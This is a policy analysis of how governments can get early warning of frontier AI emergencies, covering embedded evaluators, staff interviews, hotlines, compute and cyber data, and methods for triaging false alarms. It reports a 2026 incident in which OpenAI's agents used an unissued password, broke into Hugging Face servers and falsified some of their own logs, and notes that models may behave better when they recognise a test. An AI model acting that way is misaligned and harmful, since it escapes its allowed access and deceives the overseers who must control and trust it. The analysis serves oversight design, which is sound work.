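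Because the threshold measures hacking, a model that made AI research ten times faster but hacked poorly could fall below it. Such models may be rare, since models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. Timing is a bigger problem. If a developer uses a new model internally for four months before sharing it with anyone, and gives the government access for the full 30 days before that release, officials first see the model after three months of internal use. In the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, the runaway in AI research takes between a few days and a few months, so it could be over before officials see the model.

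Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But what happened in July supports the argument, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

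AI models can be tested between releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies planned releases. CAISI could ask for the same access every quarter, but the developers would still have to agree.

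Britain's experience shows how quickly that agreement can lapse. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. ABC News puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, so a larger budget alone would not protect CAISI from a similar refusal.

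CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. According to Reuters, a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leadership closer to the White House. A test result is of little use for warning if the office that receives it has no director and it is unclear whom the office reports to.

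Unlike the American and British testers, the European Commission can require a provider to open a general-purpose model for evaluation, and can fine a provider that refuses, under the EU's AI Act. This power is better suited to investigations than to routine warning, and it may not reach models that a company has not yet put on the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, but they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public.

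### Asking the people who build them

Wasil and colleagues proposed that an agency such as CAISI or CISA hold regular interviews with employees at frontier developers, as governments already do in nuclear security and aviation. Interviews can reveal what no test measures and no law requires anyone to report, such as a researcher's impression that nobody on the team understands the latest experiments.

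Researchers at frontier companies will discuss such matters if they trust the interviewer to protect their names. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 40- to 60-minute interviews in August and September 2025 with people including current and former research scientists at these companies. The interviewers explained at the start how they would keep participants anonymous. They asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would decide on deployment, and which red lines regulators might set. A government interviewer would also need to ask about current projects, which employees have more reason to keep secret.

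Questions that fit the 2024 scenarios and the events of July 2026 might include:

- Which research tasks do you now give to AI that a person did three months ago?
- When did an agent last do something it had no permission to do, and who heard about it?
- Has your team shortened, postponed or skipped a safety test this quarter, and why?
- Which recent result surprised you most?
- If you wanted to pause an experiment, who could overrule you?
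- Has anyone outside the company shown an unusual interest in your work?

Most of these questions are about events, because METR found that staff are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. If officials repeat the questions every quarter, they can also see when the answers start to change.

The choice of interviewees matters more than the number of interviews. Suppose that 20 of a company's 2,000 employees know about a problem. If a government interviews 30 employees picked at random, it has about a 26% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If all 20 work in a group of 200 who train, test and secure the models, and the government picks its 30 interviewees at random from that group, the chance rises to 97%. If only half of the 20 would speak openly, the chance of reaching at least one who would is about 81%. A company that chooses the interviewees, or sends a lawyer to sit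 beside them, could reduce that chance to nearly zero without formally refusing any request.

### Evaluators inside the company

Unlike an interviewer, who leaves after an hour, an embedded assessor can stay for weeks and check what people say against the records. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and proposed that every frontier developer do the same. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month.

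Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

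OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic. The table compares these terms with those for resident inspectors, the federal employees whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at US nuclear plants. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, governs the inspectors' access.

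| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A nonprofit | An AI safety organisation | A nonprofit | The federal government |
| Length of stay | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Permanent presence, with inspectors rotating |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records | Immediate, and equal to a regular plant employee's |
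| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | The commission decides what to publish |
| Who can end or narrow it | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | Only the government |

Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on the limits of the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for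 embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The restriction protects readers from rumour, but it is a poor rule for an emergency, when the first evidence may be an unconfirmed statement from one engineer.

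Even narrow access can reveal material that a government tester never sees. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in the run and search the records of what the model did. OpenAI found one of the early signs of July's trouble in such records, but only after the break-in. Apollo Research will examine internal deployment as well as training.

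The assessors will still depend partly on alerts from the company's own monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI watched its internal agents. Any gaps in a company's monitoring also limit what a government relying on it can detect.

The nuclear inspectors' main advantage in warning the government is that they work for the commission, which has legal power over the plant. An inspector who sees something alarming can call the commission. AI assessors usually produce a public report. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. That is quick for a report, but a week is a long time in an emergency. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but Transluce's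 published terms don't mention any public authority.

These agreements would be far more useful to officials if an extra clause let assessors telephone a named government office at once about an imminent danger, without the company's clearance. Ordinary findings would still go through the usual review. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation that would require evaluators inside frontier labs. A company could no longer end the arrangement if a law required it, but the evaluators would still need the right to report directly to officials to warn them in time.

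### When staff call on their own

A hotline lets employees report a concern without waiting for an interviewer or assessor to ask the right question. Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies. Staff on a general fraud or cybersecurity line might record a call about a model that can deceive its overseers but not understand why it is urgent. Callers would also need a way to reach the hotline from outside their company's network, because the AI agents they want to report may be able to read messages sent over it.

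The law protects such a caller only in some cases. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the person who first notices a problem may be a network engineer or a researcher with no safety duties. California's general whistleblower law protects such people mainly when they report a breach of the law, and much of what would worry an official about an AI project is legal.

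Federal trade-secret law has the same limit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers as well as violations. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025, and under the AI Act, the EU's general whistleblower protections apply to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026.

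Formal protection may not persuade people to speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

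In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at the company. Nobody has published a count of employees who stayed silent. But a colleague deciding whether to call a hotline doesn't know whose account is right, and has to consider that the researchers' might be. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case shows that safety staff and their employer can disagree about what an employee may tell an outside evaluator the company invited in.

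SB 53 might not have helped, because METR is not among the recipients it lists. To encourage calls, a government could publish a short list of what any employee of a frontier developer may lawfully tell it, and through which channel. Callers would then not have to rely on their own reading of a confidentiality agreement. Officials could also interview people who have recently left a developer. Former employees no longer risk dismissal, but their knowledge goes out of date within months.

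### What shows from outside

A frontier developer's computing power is hard to hide because it requires large numbers of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them need land, power and cooling. Chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers have records of what they supply. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trains a large AI model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity.

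A rough calculation shows how much notice such records could give. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips and that each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Reaching the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply would take

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

An official who learned on the first day that the chips had started a single large job would have roughly a month's notice of the resulting model. Learning of the chips' delivery would have given the official much longer, though less specific, notice.

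Officials can learn little from the same records about what a developer is doing with its machines. A busy data centre may be training a new model, serving customers or running a hundred thousand agents on AI research. If AI research accelerates out of control because of better methods rather than more chips, electricity use may barely change. A thief who only wants to run a stolen model needs far less computing power than its developer used to train it. Officials can therefore best use computing data to decide where to look and to check whether a company's account of its projects is complete.

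Cyber-defence data is more specific but arrives later. Hugging Face's evidence about the July attack included the name of an OpenAI server. With that name and an up-to-date list of the servers that frontier developers use for testing, the FBI or CISA could have connected the attack to OpenAI before the companies did. Such a list would cost little, but developers would have to keep it current.

The June executive order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that could take on some of this work. According to the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to set it up with companies that volunteered to join. It coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute repairs. Its duties don't include looking for runaway agents, but its members could share signs of an attack that moves faster than any human can or comes from a developer's test machines. They wouldn't see an agent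 that never leaves its developer's network.

Foreign intelligence is the most promising source of warning about a planned theft. In the 2024 theft scenario, a foreign state prepares before it copies anything, and its preparations may leave traces in its communications or approaches to staff. American agencies can look for those traces abroad, but their powers at home are much narrower. Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence activities, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as US persons and restricts what agencies may collect about them. The National Security Act of 1947 also bars the CIA from internal security functions. An agency that intercepts a plan to recruit an engineer will therefore usually need to involve the FBI and someone at the company with the clearance to hear the warning.

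Foreign intelligence can also reveal a dangerous AI project in another country, where the US government can't send an inspector or expect a call to its hotline. The evidence will often be a fragment, such as one official's boast or an unusual order for equipment.

Public sources cost the least, and governments can use them without a developer's permission. Outside researchers used them to find the posts that OpenAI's agents apparently left on a German website. A small team could check every day for such traces, users' complaints, and changes in what companies publish about their models. Bollinger and colleagues found that such monitoring cannot detect loss of control on its own. Its best use may be to give officials a precise question to ask a developer.

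### Secrets, surveillance and capture

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. Anthropic says details of its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing and training. For the November assessment that Anthropic redacted, METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is a sensible safeguard because it at least lets the public see where the argument is incomplete.

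A government may need the missing material itself, so it needs a different safeguard. The June order makes access subject to protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But an office that held the test results and network maps of every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce that danger by reading sensitive records on the developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions, but they would then have to trust that the records would remain there unaltered.

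Collecting more information also creates a risk of surveillance. Detailed data from a developer or a cloud company could reveal what customers ask their chatbots, and interviews could become a way to monitor employees whose politics officials dislike. Most of the indicators officials need don't require such surveillance. The number of agents, their permissions, the location of the machines and the rate of unexplained alerts reveal little about any customer. A government could limit its agreements to such indicators, forbid other uses of the data and let an outside body audit its searches.

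The NSA's role is awkward because an intelligence agency now decides which American models deserve special attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes using government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure premises. An extra assessor would take time and resources, as the paper acknowledges. The delay could matter in a review lasting at most 30 days, so the centres would probably be more useful for checking the tests between releases than for judging an urgent case.

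Capture, in which monitors come to share the interests of those they monitor, is harder to prevent. Gyges argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

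The companies and evaluators offer partial remedies. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators with equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Goodfire's case suggests why such rules are necessary. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

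The objection to METR has merit, but there is evidence that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, when the company's public account was more reassuring. The complaint about authority that can be revoked is harder to answer, and hiring more independent people would not fix that problem.

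Government staff who monitor AI can also face pressure. CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, and critics told ABC News that its findings might be altered or toned down to please the tech industry. Others thought the change could bring the center more prominence and funding. Assessors, hotline staff and cyber-defence agencies could report through more than one department, so that a single political decision would be less likely to cut off every source described here.

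### Which combination would survive a failure?

A government can't rely on any of these sources alone. The table shows which of them could give early warning of four dangers.

| Danger | Sources inside the developer | Sources outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway in AI research | Embedded assessors, interviews, hotline | Computing data, but only weakly |
| Agents escaping control | Embedded assessors, hotline | Cyber-defence data, once the agents reach somebody else |
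| Theft of model weights | Hotline, if staff notice an approach | Foreign intelligence |
| Public release of a dangerous model | Model testing, embedded assessors, hotline | Very little before the release |

In theory, embedded assessors, a hotline and foreign intelligence are enough to cover all four dangers, even if one of them fails. If the assessors leave, the hotline still covers all four. If staff stop calling the hotline, the assessors cover the research runaway, the escape and the release, and foreign intelligence covers the theft. If foreign intelligence misses the theft, an engineer whom the thief approached may still call the hotline.

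A second source of information helps much less when the same company can block both. Suppose that the assessors and the hotline each miss 30% of dangers. If their failures are independent, both miss 9% of dangers. Now suppose that in 20% of cases the developer restricts the assessors' access and frightens its staff out of calling the hotline, so neither source works, and that in the remaining cases each source independently fails 12.5% of the time. Each source still misses 30% of dangers overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3), but both now miss about 21% of them (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21).

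OpenAI was in roughly that position in autumn 2026. It set the scope of its assessors' work and decided which employees they could talk to freely. Weeks earlier, it had fired three people in a dispute partly about contact with an outside evaluator. Cyber-defence data would be a useful fourth source because no developer controls it, although it would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

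The only fallback outside the company for detecting runaway AI research is computing data, which might show nothing unusual. Congress could strengthen the combination of sources most by giving assessors a legal right to enter the company and report directly to the government, and by protecting any employee who reports a serious danger, whether or not the company has broken a law. These changes would prevent a developer from cutting off both assessors and employees in the same week.

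## How can officials tell a real emergency from a false alarm?

An office that takes reports from developers' staff, embedded assessors and the public will spend much of its time on false alarms. The first step is triage, which means sorting the reports by credibility, severity and urgency. Officials can usually decide who needs to hear about a report well before they know whether it is true.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI developer calls a government hotline at 09:10. Overnight, AI agents on an internal research project used an administrator's password that nobody had given them and copied a large set of files to a cloud account outside the company. The engineer thinks the files may include model weights, but a manager thinks the copying was probably a badly written backup.

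### Triage, step by step

1. **Log the report.** The official writes down the time, the caller's own words and a safe way to call back. The log keeps what the engineer saw (the password and the transfer) apart from what the engineer suspects (the weights). It should also allow gaps. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, civilian federal agencies must report a cyber incident within an hour of their security team identifying it. They give their best estimate where they lack facts, and may list the cause as unknown. Within another hour, CISA sends back a tracking number and a risk rating.

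2. **Check the source.** The official finds out whether the caller works at the company, in a job where they could have seen this, and whether they read the records themselves or heard about them from a colleague. A caller with a grudge may still be right. Fabrication is also possible, since AI can produce convincing false logs.

3. **Seek independent confirmation.** The cloud supplier can check whether a large transfer arrived, using records that the agents probably couldn't alter. Asking the developer may be quicker, but it could expose the caller, and the developer may consult the same logs that the engineer read.

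4. **Rate severity and urgency separately.** Severity is how bad the outcome could be, and urgency is how soon the options run out. If the files are still copying, somebody could stop the transfer in the next few minutes. If the copying ended at 04:00, the outcome could be just as bad, but the remaining option is to freeze the outside account before anyone downloads the files. A severity scale alone, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's six levels, can't show this difference.

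5. **Decide who must know now.** The official names the people to tell and sets a time to look at the report again. This decision can come after any of the earlier steps. If the transfer is still running, it should come straight after the log.

### Why most alarming reports are still false

When real emergencies are rare, most of the reports flagged by even a good check will be false alarms. Suppose that 1 report in 200 is real, and that a check flags 90% of real cases and 5% of the others. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates for AI. Out of 2,000 reports, the check would flag 9 of the 10 real emergencies and about 100 of the 1,990 false alarms.

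| | Real reports remaining | False reports remaining | Chance that a remaining report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by one check | 9 | 99.5 | 8% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |

The same result follows from the odds. A flag is 18 times more likely for a real report than for a false one (0.90 / 0.05), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18:

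1 : 199 → 18 : 199 → 324 : 199

The last figure gives 324 / (324 + 199), or about 62%.

Two of the ten real emergencies fail at least one of the two checks, so an office that dropped every report that didn't pass both would miss about a fifth of real emergencies. It should keep those reports open and review them when new information arrives.

The rise from 8% to 62% assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose an official asks the developer's security team about the transfer and then asks an embedded assessor, who looks at the same log. If the logging software labels ordinary backups as model weights, both will confirm a theft that never happened. When the second check just repeats the first, the probability stays at 8%. If the shared log causes half of the false alarms that pass the first check, those will all pass the second check too, and the probability will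 rise to only about 13%.

If agents have falsified a shared log, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their records in July, both checks can also miss a real emergency. The July case was settled by comparing evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face had collected separately.

The number of people who repeat a claim can mislead officials in the same way. Five employees who all heard about the transfer from the same engineer count as one report. An official who reads in several newspapers that a company has lost control of its AI agents should find out whether they all rely on one news agency's story.

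The share of reports that are real will also vary between sources. If 1 in 20 reports from embedded assessors is real, a single flag raises the probability that a report is real to about 49%, compared with 8% for reports from mixed sources. An office should count reports and outcomes separately for each source, although it will need years of records before the counts are useful.

### How sure must officials be before they act?

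The right level of certainty depends on what officials are about to do. Let p be the probability that a report is real, B the benefit of acting on a real one, and C the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting, p*.

A call to a duty officer takes a few minutes and may interrupt their sleep. If the benefit of a justified call is 99 times the harm from a needless one, p* is 1 / (99 + 1), so the call is worth making when the probability of a real emergency is above 1%. An order to shut down a developer's data centre could cost the company and its customers a great deal of money. If the benefit of a justified shutdown equals the harm from a needless one, p* is 50%.

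At 09:10, the engineer's report has a 0.5% chance of being real, which is too low to justify calling the duty officer or shutting down the data centre. After one flag raises the chance to 8%, an official should make the call but not shut down the data centre. After a second independent flag raises it to 62%, the shutdown is justified too. Telling someone should therefore require far less proof than intervening. An office that waits to call until it has enough proof for a shutdown will inform its superiors very late.

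The 50% figure depends on the relative sizes of B and C. Someone who thinks that a loss of control could kill millions of people will put B far above C, even for a shutdown. If B is 19 times C, the threshold is 5%, and a single flag is enough to meet it. Much of the disagreement about how readily governments should intervene is about the size of B. But C can also be larger than it looks, because a developer that suffers a needless shutdown may share less with officials afterwards. The June dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows how much harder it is to defend an intervention when nobody outside can see the evidence for it.

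Waiting for better evidence can also raise the threshold. Suppose that the second check takes a day, and that by then the thief has distributed some of the files, so a shutdown would do only half as much good. B is now half of C, and p* rises to 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%. The probability that the report is true has risen to only 62%, so even though the evidence is much stronger, the case for a shutdown was never strong enough. Officials can avoid this problem by taking less disruptive steps while they wait, such as asking the cloud supplier to freeze one account.

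If the 2,000 reports arrive over a year, one check produces about two calls a week to the duty officer, and eleven out of twelve are false alarms. Over time, the duty officer may stop listening carefully, which makes every later call less useful. It helps if the caller gives the odds along with the report: "We have confirmed a transfer but not what was in it, and reports like this are usually false."

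### What warnings of war can teach

Intelligence analysts have studied false alarms and missed warnings for decades, mostly in connection with surprise attacks. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of evidence pointing to the Japanese attack of December 1941 but failed to pick out these signals from the noise, the irrelevant or misleading signs around them. For example, American codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where the warships in Pearl Harbor lay. But Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, so the request looked less remarkable than it does now.

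OpenAI's agents and their message board are a similar case. The sightings of May and June look like an obvious signal to a reader who knows about the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff who made them were running a large hacking test in which agents did strange things all the time. An office that files odd reports together is more likely to notice when three of them describe the same thing.

The AI case differs from 1941 in two ways. American officials knew that Japan might attack and roughly what an attack would look like, so they were mainly unsure where and when it would come. An official who hears about the engineer's files may not know what kind of event they could be part of. But testers can rerun the AI incident, which was impossible with the Japanese navy's approach. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it takes the password, although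 a model that recognises the test may behave better than it did that night.

In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue against planning around a warning that leaves no doubt. Policymakers who expect such a warning have a false sense of security, and they demand near-certainty before every action, even those that take few resources.

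Analysts developed indicator lists in the field of strategic warning, the subject of *Anticipating Surprise* by the American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo. Well before a crisis, analysts list the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, then watch for them. Because they have decided in advance that each sign is important, they are less likely to explain it away when it appears. A list for AI could include the use of a credential that nobody issued, so that officials would give the engineer's call some weight even if the manager has a plausible explanation.

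Analysts who listed the signs that an army might attack could study its doctrine, exercises and earlier wars. AI has no comparable history, since nobody has confirmed a loss of control in the strict sense. Even the record for wars leans toward failed warnings, because successful ones may go unnoticed. *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo) explains that "a non-event attracts no attention". *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that scarce and inconsistent data was one of the two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI. Officials have far less data for estimating what share of reported AI emergencies are real.

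They can still find out which decisions depend on the missing number. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with three starting rates.

| Share of reports that are real | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 87% |

In every row, the probability after one flag is above the 1% threshold for calling the duty officer. After two flags, the probability in two rows, but not the first, is above the 50% threshold for a costly intervention. So an office can set its rule for telephone calls now, without knowing the true rate. The rate matters for costly interventions, so officials will have to argue about the particular case.

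Betts (1978) was more pessimistic, arguing in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that better organisation cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each failure weaken over time. He blamed major failures mostly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts who missed the relevant data. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the resulting paradox that major failures happen even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

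If Betts is right, a government should expect its AI triage to miss something and should not rely on warnings alone for its defence. The point about reforms seems especially relevant to AI, because an office set up after July 2026 might hear nothing serious for two years, lose its best staff and then receive the engineer's call. But officials can't infer from "inevitable" how often to expect failure, and an office that misses one emergency in ten is much better than one that misses five in ten.

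AI developers can also avoid some of the ambiguity that Betts describes by keeping logs that their agents cannot edit, and a government could require them to do so. A foreign army hides its plans and won't keep better records to help the other side's analysts. With these logs, officials would still have to interpret the agents' actions, but they could be more certain of what the agents did.

### The cyber severity schema

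Since 2016, US agencies have rated cyber incidents on a common scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. It covers effects on public health and safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. The levels below come from the original edition of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
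| 1, low | Unlikely to affect these interests |
| 2, medium | May affect them |
| 3, high | Likely to have a demonstrable impact |
| 4, severe | Likely to have a significant impact |
| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure services, the national government or American lives |

An incident at Level 3 or above counts as "significant", and the agencies may form a joint group to handle it. CISA's draft update of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) applies its decision steps from Level 2. The agencies rate incidents by consensus, and the NSC decides if they can't agree. Britain has a similar scale with six categories, but only its National Cyber Security Centre and law enforcement can assign them, according to the NCSC. This should reduce both disputes over ratings and second opinions.

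CISA also calculates a score for each incident. Its staff rate features such as the effect on services, the type of information lost, the difficulty of recovery and where in the network the activity appeared. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a weighted average of these ratings gives a score from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a priority level. The broader schema has no such formula. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticises the 2016 directive behind the schema for not providing a standard method of ranking incidents, and warns that ad hoc judgements will cause confusion just when agencies need to coordinate.

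Level 0 is a bigger problem for AI reports because it groups unsubstantiated events with ones that don't matter. A first report that somebody has stolen a frontier model's weights is almost by definition unsubstantiated, so an official who followed the wording could give it the same level as a failed login. An AI version should record how credible a report is separately from how bad the event would be.

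The schema's ratings also depend on what an attacker seems to intend. Experts objected to this when the schema was new, according to The Christian Science Monitor, because the more severe ratings imply that the hackers meant to cause something such as a physical consequence. A senior official defended the scale as a framework whose ratings would change as agencies learned more. Nobody knows what the agents in the engineer's report were trying to achieve, and an official who waited to find out would lose hours.

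### The health decision instrument

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may become an international public health emergency. Officials use a flowchart in the regulations, called the decision instrument, to identify these events.

A few diseases skip the questions. Even one case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza requires notification. For other events, officials answer four questions, which PAHO's *Risk assessment*, from the Pan American Health Organization, lists. In simpler words, they are:

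- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Could it well spread to other countries?
- Could it well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are "yes", the government has 24 hours from its assessment to notify the WHO. If fewer than two are, officials should keep the case open and reassess it when more information becomes available, according to the flowchart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*.

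The regulations also cover governments that lack the information to answer the questions. The 2024 amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), changed the wording so that such a government "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO advised. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* allows officials to discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease with the WHO before a laboratory confirms it.

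### One report, two tools

The health questions need some changes to fit the engineer's report. Instead of spread to other countries, officials could ask about spread beyond the developer's own machines. Instead of restrictions on travel or trade, they could ask whether other organisations need to block the model or disconnect their systems. By mid-morning, the cloud supplier has confirmed a large transfer but cannot read the files.

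| | Cyber severity schema | Health instrument, adapted for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | How bad is this likely to be? | Do we have to tell somebody? |
| If the files are a backup | Level 1 | Unusual: yes. Spread: yes. Notify |
| If the files are model weights | Level 3 or higher | Serious: yes. Unusual: yes. Spread: yes. Notify |
| While nobody knows | Level 0 or 2, depending on the official | Serious: unknown. Unusual: yes. Spread: yes. Notify |
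| Time allowed | For federal agencies, one hour to report and one for CISA to rate | 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 to notify |

The schema's answer depends on what the files contain, which officials don't know on Tuesday morning. The yes-or-no health questions have the same answers in every row, because agents that take a password and send files outside are unusual whatever the files contain. The health questions therefore work better for the first decision, which is whether to tell anyone. The schema is more useful once officials know enough to compare this incident with others that need the same staff.

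The health deadlines are much too slow to copy. Together they allow 72 hours, but OpenAI's agents took control of several of Hugging Face's server clusters in less than 13. CISA's two-hour deadline would suit the engineer's report better.

Two studies have tested the health instrument, and both found that it flags most events of real concern, along with many false alarms. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), an investigator applied the instrument's questions to 175 past disease events, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

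| | Instrument says notify | Instrument says don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of international concern | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| Not of international concern | 80 | 49 | 129 |

The instrument caught 96% of the real concerns, but it also flagged 62% of the other events. About 35% of the flagged events were real, far more than the 8% in the earlier example, because more than a quarter of these events were real to begin with. A flag from the instrument multiplies the odds that an event is real by only about 1.5. If 1 AI report in 200 is real, a flag from a tool of this quality would raise the probability from 0.5% to about 0.8%, just below the threshold for calling the duty officer. Reaching the threshold would require confirmation from the cloud supplier or sharper questions.

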